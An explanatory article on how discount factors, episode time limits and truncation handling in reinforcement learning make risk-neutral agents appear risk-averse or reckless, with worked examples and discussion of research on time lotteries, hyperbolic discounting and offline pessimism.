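# How discounting and episode time limits shape trained agents' choices among delayed, risky outcomes

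## What determines how a trained agent values a late or uncertain payoff?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called an *agent*, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that produce more reward. Engineers have trained game players, robot controllers and language models this way. In most such tasks, the important rewards come late and are often uncertain, so the training setup needs a rule for weighing a small, certain gain soon against a larger, uncertain one later.

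The task sets the size and probability of each payoff. How much a delay reduces a payoff's value depends largely on settings an engineer chooses: the discount factor, the length of an episode, and how the software treats an episode it cuts short.

### A cart at a fork

A cart is at a fork in a track. The left branch leads in 5 steps to a platform where unloading gives a certain reward of 10. The right branch leads in 60 steps to a platform where unloading gives a reward of 30 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. All other steps give zero reward, and unloading ends the run.

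The *state* is the cart's position. The agent has two *actions* at the fork, left and right. Further along it can only roll on, and at a platform it can only unload. The *reward* is the number that follows an action, here 0 except at the platforms. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. An *episode* is one run from the fork to the unloading.

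To compare the branches, the agent needs one number for a whole stream of rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the usual one, the *return*:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The *value function* gives the average return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy.

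For a single prize the sum shrinks to one term. If a prize x comes after t steps with probability p, the return is γ^t·x with probability p and zero otherwise, so its average is

value = p · γ^t · x

With γ = 0.99, going left is worth 1 × 0.99⁵ × 10 = 9.51 and going right is worth 0.5 × 0.99⁶⁰ × 30 = 8.21, so the best policy turns left. With γ = 1, the values are 10 and 15, so the best policy turns right. The best policy switches at a γ just under 0.993. The prizes and odds are the same in both cases, but an observer who saw only the left turn might well attribute it to risk aversion.

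### What γ means in steps

Two conversions help show how far ahead an agent's choices reach under a discount factor γ such as 0.99. A reward loses half its weight after ln(½)/ln(γ) steps, and the weights on all steps from now on add up to 1/(1 − γ).

| γ | Steps until a reward loses half its weight | Sum of all weights | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | 10 | 0.00003 |
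| 0.99 | about 69 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 1 | never | unlimited | 1 |

At γ = 0.99, 69 extra steps of delay reduce a payoff's value to the agent as much as halving the prize or the odds. The discount weights sum to 100, but the first 100 steps account for only about 63 of that and later steps for the remaining 37, so it is imprecise to say that the agent "looks 100 steps ahead".

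Small changes in the discount factor γ matter a good deal when it is near 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant, endless reward worth over 10% more, because the sum of the weights goes from 100 to 111. The length of a step also matters. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second gives a horizon of about two seconds. Halving the step without changing γ cuts the horizon to about one second.

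Murphy gives two reasons for setting the discount factor γ below 1. It keeps the return finite when the rewards never stop, and it encourages the agent to reach its goal sooner. Murphy also reads 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Pitis, however, argues that researchers adopted a fixed γ for practical convenience and never established that it suits preferences in general. In one counterexample, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but not climb back up. Pitis assigns the possible routes utilities that violate none of seven axioms of rational choice, and shows that no three-state model with a fixed γ below 1 can reproduce them. An agent's γ is therefore weak evidence of how much its designer minds waiting.

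Discounting reduces a reward's value gradually as the delay grows. A *horizon*, the number of steps over which rewards count, can also end abruptly. If the cart's task really lasts 50 steps, the right-hand prize at step 60 is worth nothing at any γ, while the left-hand prize keeps its discounted value. With a fixed, known end, the return is finite even without discounting, so γ can be 1.

### Attitudes to risk and to delay

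A *risk-neutral* learner ranks options only by expected return. Suppose both platforms were 60 steps away, one paying a sure 15 and the other an even chance of 30. With γ = 0.99, each would be worth 8.21 at the fork, so a risk-neutral learner would be indifferent between them. A *risk-averse* learner would take the sure 15, and would still take the sure payoff if it were slightly smaller, say 14. An *impatient* learner values the same prize more if it comes earlier, and will give up part of a prize to have it sooner. Any γ between 0 and 1 produces impatience, even when every payoff is certain.

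The standard objective of reinforcement learning is the expected return, which is risk-neutral. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) uses that label in its formal definition. Researchers who work on risk treat this neutrality as a shortcoming. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) lists medical treatment and finance among the uses for which an average may be inadequate, and *R2L* (2025) explains that a policy can perform well on average and still be highly unreliable. These researchers replace the average with another score of the possible returns, such as the mean of the worst few per cent.

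If an agent is trained only to maximize expected return, its objective doesn't favor less variable outcomes. When such an agent turns down a gamble, the reason must be something else, perhaps the timing of the prize, a deadline, or errors in its learned values.

An agent's choices also depend on the units of reward, because an agent that is risk-neutral in return may not be risk-neutral in money. Suppose an engineer sets the reward to the square root of the coins that an agent collects. A sure 40 coins then yields a reward of 6.3, while a 50% chance of 100 coins yields 5 on average. The agent takes the 40, although the gamble averages 50 coins. It is still risk-neutral in return, and its caution about coins comes from the reward function, which the engineer may not have intended.

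### Learning a value from the next value

A learning agent doesn't know the odds and distances that the formula needs, so it must estimate values from experience. One method, Monte Carlo estimation, runs an episode to the end, then moves the estimate for each visited state slightly towards the discounted total of the rewards that followed it. This requires complete episodes, and the estimates are noisy because one lucky or unlucky unloading changes the whole total.

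Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After every step it forms a target,

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

and moves the estimate for the state just left part of the way towards it. Updating one estimate from another in this manner is *bootstrapping*.

On the left branch, if all estimates start at zero and each update covers half the distance to its target, the first run raises the platform's estimate from 0 to 5, halfway to the reward of 10. Every other square stays at zero because the next square's estimate was still zero when the cart left it. In the second run, the square before the platform has a target of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so its estimate rises to about 2.5, while the platform's rises to 7.5. Nonzero estimates spread back one square per run and reach the fork on the sixth. After many runs, with progressively smaller updates if the task involves chance,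 the estimates settle at the values the formula gives, which are 10 on the platform, 9.90 one step back, 9.80 two steps back, and 9.51 at the fork.

### Two kinds of ending

The target refers to a next state. When an episode ends, what to use for that state depends on why it ended.

*Termination* is an ending that is part of the task. Once the cart has unloaded, no further reward can come, so the next value is zero and the target is the reward alone. *Truncation*, or a timeout, comes from outside the task, usually from a step limit. Engineers set these limits to restart the environment often and show the agent more varied situations. Rewards could have continued after the cutoff, so the target should still include γ times the estimated value of the state where the episode stopped. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) named this rule *partial-episode bootstrapping* in *Time Limits in Reinforcement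 Learning*.

If episodes are limited to 50 steps, purely for convenience in training, a cart on the right branch stops 10 steps short of the platform, on a square whose true value is 15 × 0.99¹⁰ = 13.57. If the software treats the stop as a truncation, and the estimate for that square is accurate, the target for the last step is 0.99 × 13.57 = 13.43. If it treats the stop as a termination, the target is 0, and the error spreads back along the track. Treating the stop as a truncation, which is correct here, works only if some episodes start further along, since otherwise the agent never reaches the platform and has nothing from which to estimate that square's value. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states for this reason.

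Whether a time limit is a termination or a truncation depends on the task and can't be determined from elapsed time alone. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software library for training environments, illustrates this with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car can cross the line on a path that would have ended in a crash a moment later, without penalty. If it is a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, giving up some speed near the line for safety.

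### Objective, algorithm and behaviour

The objective that the engineer states, the quantity that the algorithm works on, and what the finished policy does can differ. People often explain a trained agent's choice by saying that it "maximises expected return", which does not distinguish between the three.

Agents are commonly trained with a different discount factor, γ, from the one used to score them. In one set of experiments, Pardo and colleagues trained simulated robots with γ = 0.99, mostly on episodes of 1,000 steps, but scored the results by the undiscounted sum of rewards. Seen from the first step, the last reward of such an episode has a weight of about 0.00004 in training and 1 in the score. The thesis *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) notes that a lower γ generally makes training with neural networks much more stable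 than γ = 1, even where the goal calls for no discounting. The γ in a configuration file may therefore have been chosen to keep training stable, in which case it is weak evidence of how anyone wanted the agent to trade a late payoff against an early one.

The algorithm may not maximise the discounted return either. Murphy explains that the temporal-difference update does not follow the gradient of any objective function, because its target contains the estimates it is changing. The estimates converge on the correct values under suitable conditions when each state has its own table entry, but they may diverge when a neural network replaces the table.

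A trained agent's policy doesn't always reveal a preference about delay, because its objective sometimes rates an early and a late payoff equally. Murphy gives a small example, a row of three cells with a reward of 1 for entering the goal at one end. With γ = 0.9, moving from the middle cell towards the goal is worth 0.9, and moving away first and then coming back is worth 0.73. With γ = 1, both are worth exactly 1. An agent that takes the detour can then be as good by the undiscounted objective as one that heads straight for the goal, so the detour isn't evidence of patience.

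Training may also fail to find the action that the objective favours. In the fork example with γ = 1, going right is worth 15 and going left is worth 10. With one-step updates, the estimate for going left turns positive on the sixth run along that branch. The estimate for going right cannot turn positive before the sixty-first run along the right branch, and it takes even longer if the first unloading there pays nothing. An agent that explores little may settle on the left branch long before then. Its choice would look the same as that of an agent with γ = 0.99 and accurate values, which also goes left.

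## When does discounting look like risk aversion, and when like recklessness?

A risk-neutral agent chooses by expected discounted return, which already accounts for delay, but someone watching the agent often sees only the payoffs and their odds. An observer who ignores the delay has to explain the agent's choices by its attitude to risk. The agent looks risk-averse if the prize comes late and reckless if the penalty does.

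### A late prize

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can take a sure reward of 50 now or a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 120 after 30 steps. Without discounting, the gamble is worth 60 on average, so it is the better choice. But discounting over 30 steps multiplies its value by about 0.74, which reduces it to about 44, so the agent takes the sure 50.

An economist who knew nothing of the delay would probably describe this choice with power utility, a standard formula for converting an amount x into its value to the chooser:

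u(x) = x^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

The number ρ (rho) is the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*. A chooser is risk-neutral when ρ is 0, risk-averse when it is positive, and risk-seeking when it is negative. Preferring the sure 50 requires 50^(1 − ρ) to be at least half of 120^(1 − ρ). Taking logarithms gives 1 − ρ ≤ ln 2 / ln 2.4 = 0.79, so the economist concludes that ρ is at least about 0.21. The economist would get a narrower estimate by offering a range of sure amounts. The agent switches from the gamble to the sure amount at 44.4, which corresponds to ρ = 0.30.

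In fact the agent's ρ is zero, and the economist has measured the delay. For a prize that comes after t steps with probability p, and otherwise nothing, the coefficient inferred from the switching point is

apparent ρ = t·ln(1/γ) / [ln(1/p) + t·ln(1/γ)]

The apparent ρ does not depend on the size of the prize. An economist who repeated the test with prizes of 12, 120 and 1,200, at the same odds and delay, would get 0.30 every time and might well take that as confirmation of risk aversion. But the apparent ρ does change with the delay, from 0 with no delay to 0.59 at 100 steps. It also changes with the odds. At a delay of 30 steps, it is 0.12 for a 10% chance of the prize and 0.74 for a 90% chance, so the agent looks more risk-averse when the prize is more likely. The agent would also take 90 now over a guaranteed 120 after 30 steps, because discounting reduces the 120 to 88.8. Attitude to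 risk can't explain that choice, since neither option is risky.

In the original choice, the agent gambles on the 120 if it would come within 18 steps and takes the sure 50 if the delay is longer.

The same agent can just as easily look like a gambler. Suppose the sure 50 comes after 30 steps, so its discounted value is 37, and the alternative is an even chance of 80 now, worth 40 on average. The agent gambles, although before discounting it gives up a certain 50 for an average of 40. The economist would now need a ρ of about −0.47 or lower to explain this choice.

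### A late penalty

The stakes for an engineer are higher when outcomes include losses. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states. In the ordinary state, the agent can play safe, which yields 0 and changes nothing, or gamble, which yields 1. Each gamble has a 1% chance of moving the agent to a bad state that it can never leave, where every step yields −10.

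With γ = 0.9, the risk-neutral agent gambles, at every step, until it falls. Discount weights at that γ add up to 10, so a penalty of 10 per step for ever comes to −100. The fall takes effect one step after the gamble, so the expected cost of a single gamble is 0.01 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.9. The gamble pays 1. The agent comes out 0.1 ahead each time, and the value V of gambling at every opportunity follows from

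V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.99 × V − 0.01 × 100)

which gives V = 0.1 / 0.109 = 0.917. Thoppe and colleagues report this figure for gambling and 0.826 for playing safe. The safe action has a positive value only because the agent can go back to gambling one step later, and 0.9 × 0.917 is 0.826.

For any discount factor γ, a gamble is worth taking if its reward of 1 exceeds 0.01 × γ × 10/(1 − γ). This simplifies to 1 − γ > 0.1 × γ, or γ < 1/1.1, which is about 0.909. A difference of less than 0.01 in the discount factor can therefore determine whether the agent risks a permanent disaster.

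| γ | Value of a permanent −10 per step | Expected cost of one gamble | Net gain from one gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20 | 0.1 | +0.9 | gamble |
| 0.9 | −100 | 0.9 | +0.1 | gamble |
| 0.909… | −110 | 1.0 | 0 | indifferent |
| 0.95 | −200 | 1.9 | −0.9 | safe |
| 0.99 | −1,000 | 9.9 | −8.9 | safe |

Judged without discounting, the gambling policy is close to the worst possible in this small world. An agent that follows it has a 63% chance of having fallen by step 100, and its long-run average reward per step approaches −10, compared with 0 for playing safe. To an observer, the agent appears to be risking ruin for small gains. But it has the odds right, and its objective does not favor risk. It gambles because discounting makes a permanent loss count as only ten steps' worth of that loss.

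A higher discount factor lowers the risk an agent will accept, but not to zero. If each gamble pays g and carries a chance q of permanently losing L per step, the agent's choice flips at γ = g / (g + q·L). Cutting the chance of falling from 1% to 0.1% raises this threshold to 0.9901, so an agent with γ = 0.99 narrowly prefers to gamble. The same agent took a sure 50 over an even chance of 120. It would look cautious in that test and reckless in this one, even though its discount factor and risk-neutral objective are the same in both.

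Thoppe and colleagues built their example to show the effect of an objective that really is risk-averse. They use an operator (a rule for updating value estimates) that Porteus studied in 1975. It keeps the usual target, but where the next state is uncertain, it replaces the average value with the *entropic risk*. To compute this, one multiplies each possible value by −θ, takes the exponential, averages the results, takes the logarithm, and divides by −θ. The exponential gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, and a larger θ makes the objective more risk-averse.

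In the example, θ is 0.1 and γ is still 0.9. An agent that gambles once and then plays safe faces a next value of 0 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. The average of this next value is −1, but its entropic risk is about −54. Multiplying the entropic risk by 0.9 and adding the reward of 1 gives the gamble a value of −47.59. The safe action has a value of 0, so the agent plays safe.

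A risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.95 also plays safe. The risk-averse agent refuses the gamble because its objective penalises rare disasters, while the risk-neutral agent refuses because the disaster lasts a long time and it counts more of that time. Their refusals look identical, so telling the agents apart requires further choices in which only the odds or only the delay changes. Slight risk aversion is also enough to change the choice. With γ held at 0.9, the operator's choice flips at a θ of about 0.0021, roughly a fiftieth of the value in the paper.

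Discounting can look like risk aversion when losses come early and gains come late. An agent with γ = 0.99 might be offered an even chance of losing 10 immediately or gaining 12 after 30 steps. Without discounting, the gamble's expected value is +1. Discounting reduces the gain to 8.9 but leaves the loss at 10, so the expected value falls to −0.56. The agent declines, as a risk-averse one might.

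### A known prize on an unknown date

So far, the agent has known when each payoff would come. Uncertainty about the timing also makes the agent appear to have an attitude to risk, even when the payoff is guaranteed.

An agent with γ = 0.9 values a prize of 1 at 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 if it comes at step 10. If the prize comes at step 0 or step 20 with equal chance, the average date is still step 10, but the value is (1 + 0.12)/2 = 0.56. The agent much prefers the random date. It would choose a fixed date instead only if that date were step 5 or earlier.

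The reason is that the discount weight γ^t is *convex*, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then flattens. Moving the prize from step 10 to step 0 adds 0.65 to its value, while moving it from step 10 to step 20 subtracts only 0.23. A gamble between steps 0 and 20 therefore gains more from an early prize than it loses from a late one. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The agent is still neutral about the spread of its return, but because that return is a curved function of the date, it cannot also be neutral about the spread of the date.

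The effect's strength depends on how much γ^t curves over the possible dates, and the effect disappears at γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, the same comparison gives 0.909 for the random date and 0.904 for the fixed one, a gap that errors in an agent's learned values could easily hide.

For a loss, the preference reverses. A penalty of 1 is worth −0.35 at step 10 and −0.56 on average if it is equally likely to fall at step 0 or step 20, so the agent prefers the fixed date. The same convex discount curve leads the agent to choose a random date for a delivery and a fixed date for a fine, although an observer might suspect two separate attitudes toward risk.

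### Do people choose this way?

Economists have studied such choices in people. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) calls a fixed prize with a random date a *time lottery*. The standard economic model, expected discounted utility, resembles a reinforcement learning agent's objective, except that a utility function first converts money into value. Under this model, people must be risk-seeking over time lotteries. The utility function doesn't affect this as long as the prize has positive utility, because both options offer the same prize. Berman and Kirstein (2021) point out in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* that any convex discount function gives the same prediction, not only γ^t.

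DeJarnette and colleagues tested the prediction with real payments. According to Berman and Kirstein, who reanalysed the data, 196 students each answered five questions in the main part of the experiment, and a random draw decided which answer counted for payment. In one version, the first question was a choice between $20 in two weeks for certain and $20 with a 75% chance of coming in one week and a 25% chance of coming in five. Both options have an average wait of two weeks. A die roll at the end of the session settled the date, so the students would not have spent weeks wondering when they would be paid.

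Under the standard model, nobody would choose the less risky date, but between 37% and 73% of the students did, depending on the question and on which of two versions of the experiment they took. The versions differed in the amounts, dates or odds of some questions. On the first question, which was similar in both, the shares were 66% and 56%. DeJarnette and colleagues conclude that almost all their subjects violated the model's prediction.

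That conclusion is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), a theoretical paper that cites the experiment, reports that 2.9% of subjects chose the riskier date every time and 12.4% always chose the safer one. A student who answered five questions by tossing a coin would choose the riskier date every time with probability 1/32, or 3.1%. The 2.9% is therefore about what we would expect if subjects were indifferent. The 12.4% is well above chance and points to real risk aversion in a minority.

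Indifferent students would also have lost little money. Someone who discounts money by 1% a week and follows the standard model gains about a third of a cent by choosing the random date in the $20 question. Even at 10% a week, the gain is about 25 cents. The experiment is good evidence that people lack a steady preference for random dates, but much weaker evidence that they generally dislike such dates.

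An earlier study came out more strongly for dislike. Onay and Öncüler (2007), in *Intertemporal choice under timing risk*, ran three experiments and found people averse to timing risk. The first of them had 55 economics undergraduates, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. It also included losses, and Berman and Kirstein give the share of answers that contradicted discounted expected utility in each case:

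| Average wait | Gain of 160 lira | Loss of 140 lira |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 22% | 9% |
| 6 months | 62% | 40% |
| 2 months | 75% | 93% |

When the wait averaged nine months, most students chose as the model predicts, taking the random date for a gain and the fixed date for a loss. When it averaged two months, most took the fixed date for a gain and the random date for a loss. The two cases also differed in the odds and in the spread of possible dates, so the shorter wait may not have caused the reversal. Still, the pattern doesn't fit a general preference for or against random dates.

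### Stochastic impatience

Adding some risk aversion to the standard model can accommodate the choice of a fixed date over a random one. But DeJarnette and colleagues' main theoretical result is that, within a very broad class of models, accommodating even one such choice means giving up a property they call *Stochastic Impatience*.

Suppose an agent must choose between two coin-toss gambles. In the first, heads brings a prize of 20 at step 0 and tails brings 10 at step 20. In the second, heads brings 10 at step 0 and tails brings 20 at step 20. Stochastic Impatience means preferring the first gamble, which pairs the larger prize with the earlier date. A risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.9 prefers it because its expected discounted value is 10.6, compared with 6.2 for the second.

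The conflict appears if we try to make the agent less fond of random dates by passing each discounted prize v = x·γ^t through a concave function (one that bends downwards) before averaging. The natural logarithm is just concave enough to remove the preference. Since ln v = ln x + t·ln γ is linear in the date t, the agent is indifferent between a random date and a fixed one with the same average. But it is also indifferent between the two pairings, because both contain the same two prizes and the same two dates. A more concave function, such as −1/v, makes the agent prefer the fixed date, which scores −2.9 against −4.6 for the random date when the prize is 1. It also reverses the agent's preference between the pairings. Putting the larger prize on the earlier date scores −0.44 and putting it on the later date scores −0.26, so the agent would rather have the 20 late.

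DeJarnette and colleagues offer two solutions. The first keeps Stochastic Impatience but applies the *independence* rule only to lotteries within a single period, not across periods. Under this rule, mixing two options with the same third option should not change their ranking. The second solution drops Stochastic Impatience and generalises expected discounted utility.

*Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) narrows the conflict by proving that Stochastic Impatience and aversion to random dates can coexist even within expected utility. The clash it describes involves a further condition, No Future Bias, which says roughly that a given delay should not matter more when it lies further off. Without that condition, the two can coexist if, for example, the weight of a reward at step t is 1 − (t/40)² up to step 40, which falls slowly at first and faster later. A prize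 at step 10 is worth 0.94, while a prize equally likely to arrive at step 0 or step 20 is worth 0.88 on average, so the agent prefers the fixed date. It also still prefers to get the larger prize early, because the weight always falls with time. A hard deadline has a similar effect, with a weight that stays level and then drops to zero.

*Monotone additive statistics* reaches a related result for *stationary* preferences, which don't change when every date shifts by the same amount. The standard model has this property, but so do many other ways of extending discounting to random dates. Some of these are averse to timing risk, and others are averse in one choice and seeking in another. For example, a chooser who replaces a random date with its average and discounts that will use the same γ as the standard model for fixed dates, but will be indifferent to timing risk. People's impatience over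 fixed dates therefore doesn't determine how they should feel about random ones. In reinforcement learning, the agent's objective is an average of discounted rewards, so γ brings with it a preference for random dates, whether or not the engineer wanted one.

### Growth rates as a rival account

Berman and Kirstein instead suppose that people maximise the growth rate of their wealth. They ask how to compute that rate when the waiting time is random, and the two natural methods give different results.

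In the $20 question, the fixed date pays $20 in two weeks, or $10 a week. One way to value the random date is to average its two possible rates, $20 a week for the early outcome and $4 a week for the late one. The average is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = $16 a week, so the random date looks far better. Berman and Kirstein call this the *ensemble* approach and show that it is equivalent to expected discounted utility with linear utility and a discount weight of 1/t. Because that weight is convex, the approach also predicts a preference for random dates.

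Alternatively, someone could take the random date over and over, with each round starting when the last one pays. After many rounds, the money earned divided by the time elapsed approaches $20 per two weeks, which is again $10 a week, so the two options are equally good on this *time* approach. Berman and Kirstein favour it because a person can experience the rate it describes, whereas no sequence of payments would yield $16 a week.

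A learning agent's response to uncertain timing depends on what happens after the prize. When the choice repeats, an early payment lets the next round start sooner and a late one delays it, and the two effects balance. An agent trained on average reward per step over an endless run of such rounds would be indifferent to the uncertain timing, but an agent that faces the choice once and discounts the prize would not.

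The time approach predicts indifference, which fits the 196 students' mixed choices better than a universal preference for random dates does. But it doesn't explain why more students chose the safer date when the ensemble rate exceeded the time rate by a larger amount. Where the gap was $7.3 a week, 73% chose the safer date, while in one question with a gap of $1.7 only 37% did. Careless answers from people who otherwise followed the standard model wouldn't produce this pattern either, since a larger gap should make the random date more tempting. Berman and Kirstein allow that effects outside their model may be at work. They also note that studies of other animals report a stable preference for random delays across many species, so the human results are an exception.

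### Which timing produces which appearance

The table collects the choices of risk-neutral agents worked out above, by the sign and timing of the payoffs.

| Payoff and timing | Options | γ | Choice | Apparent attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky gain late, sure gain now | 50 now, or 50% chance of 120 after 30 steps | 0.99 | sure gain | risk-averse |
| Risky gain now, sure gain late | 50% chance of 80 now, or 50 after 30 steps | 0.99 | gamble | risk-seeking |
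| Gain now, possible loss spread over the future | 0, or 1 with a 1% chance of −10 per step for ever | 0.9 | gamble | reckless |
| Possible loss now, possible gain late | nothing, or an even chance of −10 now or +12 after 30 steps | 0.99 | nothing | risk-averse |
| Certain gain, date uncertain | +1 at step 10, or at step 0 or 20 | 0.9 | random date | risk-seeking about dates |
| Certain loss, date uncertain | −1 at step 10, or at step 0 or 20 | 0.9 | fixed date | risk-averse about dates |

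## Is a lower discount factor a form of caution?

Discounting can make a risk-neutral agent look cautious. Two formal results suggest a closer link between the discount factor γ and danger. Both are mathematically sound, but neither shows that a low γ is cautious in general. In one, γ is the probability that the agent survives to the next step. In the other, lowering γ gives the same policy as planning for the worst environment in a certain set.

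### A chance of stopping at every step

Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all, but after each step the process stops with probability 1 − γ and pays nothing more. To collect the reward at step t, the agent has to get past t of these chances, which happens with probability γ^t. Its expected total is therefore

E[r₀] + γ·E[r₁] + γ²·E[r₂] + …

This is also the expected discounted return in a process that never stops early. The two quantities are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximizes both. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) proves the equivalence and builds on it.

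For the cart at the fork, γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. The cart survives 5 steps with probability 0.951 and 60 steps with probability 0.547. Multiplying by the average prizes of 10 and 15 gives 9.51 and 8.21, the same values as before. If carts on this track really do break down at that rate, turning left is the correct choice for a risk-neutral agent. If they don't, the agent still acts as if they did.

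Discounting acts like a risk of breakdown that is the same whatever the agent does. A lower γ therefore gives the agent a reason to collect rewards sooner. Caution usually means choosing actions that make a breakdown less likely, and a lower γ gives the agent no reason to do that.

The equivalence also covers only the average return, so it matters to a risk-averse agent whether γ represents delay or danger. A guaranteed prize of 30 at step 60, discounted at γ = 0.99, always returns 16.4. With no discounting but a 1% chance of losing the prize at each step, the return is 30 with probability 0.547 and otherwise 0, which has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 15. A risk-neutral agent would turn down a sure 16 in either case. An agent that scores its return by entropic risk, with an aversion parameter β of 0.1, would turn it down only in the first case, because it scores the discounted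 prize at 16.4 and the risky one at 7.3.

### When the hazard is unknown

A fixed γ corresponds to a hazard that is constant and known. Fedus and colleagues relax this with a result they take from the biologist Peter Sozou (1998). Suppose each episode has its own hazard rate h, which the agent can't observe. Given h, the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−ht). Suppose also that h varies between episodes according to an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)·e^(−h/k). Averaging the survival chance over all possible hazards gives

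∫ (1/k)·e^(−h/k)·e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Weights of this form are called *hyperbolic*. They fall quickly at first and then much more slowly than γ^t. Psychologists have fitted them to the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons, and they can make a chooser reverse a preference as the payoffs draw nearer.

| Steps survived | Weight if the hazard is known to be 0.05 | Weight if it is unknown, with mean 0.05 | Expected hazard after surviving this long |
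|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.17 | 0.008 |

The last column shows why the decline is slow. An agent that has lasted 100 steps is probably in one of the safer episodes, so the estimated risk at its next step is lower than it was at the start. A reward 100 steps away counts about 25 times as much under the unknown hazard as under the known one, although the average hazard is the same. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore makes this agent more patient, whereas one might expect it to make a cautious planner less patient.

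Hyperbolic weights don't fit ordinary temporal-difference learning, which multiplies the next state's value by the same γ at every step. Fedus and colleagues instead learn values for many discount factors at once and combine them in a weighted sum. This works because 1/(1 + kt) is the average of γ^(kt) over all γ between 0 and 1.

In a small test environment called Pathworld, the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path i is i² steps long and pays i at the end. The agent trains without any hazard but with hyperbolic discounting. At test time its rewards are not discounted, and each episode has a hidden hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with k = 0.05. The true value of path i is i/(1 + 0.05·i²), so paths 4 and 5 tie for best at 2.22. An agent with γ = 0.99 would choose path 7, which it values at 4.28 but which has a true value of 2.03.

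With the correct k, the learned values had a mean squared error of 0.002, while agents with a single discount factor had errors from 0.566 to 2.809. A γ of 0.975 picked the right path but misjudged the paths' values. The advantage depends on knowing the hazard distribution fairly well. When the agent assumed half the true k, the error rose to 0.814, worse than the best single γ. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution instead, the error was 0.235 with hyperbolic weights and 0.266 with γ = 0.975, a small difference.

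On Atari games, hyperbolic weights made no clear difference. An agent acting on hyperbolic values beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 games, but an agent that learned the same set of values and acted on an ordinary exponential one did about as well. Fedus and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from learning several horizons at once. They expect hyperbolic weights to help only when the hazard is uncertain and the agent must choose between small early rewards and large late ones.

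### Planning for the worst model

The argument from pessimism comes from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try out actions for itself. It may greatly overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the data, and so favour them. Many offline methods therefore build in pessimism, for instance by lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar actions or by planning for the worst environment consistent with the data.

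*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) argues that lowering the discount factor γ has an effect similar to planning for the worst case. The paper considers a set of variants of one environment model. In each variant, every transition follows the original model with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, the agent instead jumps to a state drawn from another distribution, which can be anything but must be the same for all states and actions. By Lemma 3.4, the policy that does best under the worst variant with discount factor γ is also the best policy for the original model with the lower discount factor (1 − ε)γ, and the two value functions differ only by a constant.

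The proof is short. The worst variant always sends the jumping agent to the state with the lowest value, V_min, so the value of an action is

reward + γ·(1 − ε) × expected value of the next state + γ·ε·V_min

The last term is the same for every action in every state. The remaining terms are the usual formula with γ·(1 − ε) in place of γ.

Hu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, so no state is worse than one that gives no reward forever. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 is equivalent to keeping it at 0.99 and sending the agent to such a state with probability ε = 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 4%, at each transition. Only 8% of runs would get through the 60 transitions on the cart's right branch without ending up there. The value of going right therefore falls from 8.21 to 0.69, while the value of going left falls only from 9.51 to 7.74.

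Planning for the worst variant here leads to the same actions as planning for the most favourable one. The constant term can't change which action is best, whether the jump leads to the worst state or the best. The policy that is optimal at γ = 0.95 is therefore optimal at γ = 0.99 for every variant in the set. Pessimism normally helps offline because it penalises unfamiliar actions more than familiar ones, but this kind penalises all actions equally.

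### When the future holds losses

When future rewards are negative, a lower discount factor makes an agent less cautious, because it gives less weight to future losses. Suppose an agent can take a penalty of 5 now to avoid a certain penalty of 10 at step 30. With γ = 0.99, the later penalty is equivalent to a penalty of 7.4 now, so the agent takes the penalty of 5. With γ = 0.95, it is equivalent to only 2.1 now, so the agent accepts the later penalty.

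The agent with the lower γ acts as if each transition had a 4% chance of jumping to a state with zero value, where the penalty is never applied. Over 30 steps, that would give it a 71% chance of avoiding the penalty. Such a jump is bad for an agent that expects a reward, but this agent expects a penalty, so lowering γ here amounts to optimism.

Sending the agent to the true worst state doesn't restore caution either. The lemma's algebra still holds, but the planner acts as if its choices barely affect whether it ends up there. In the earlier example of a permanent loss, the worst variant would keep sending the agent to the bad state whatever it did, so avoiding one gamble would help little.

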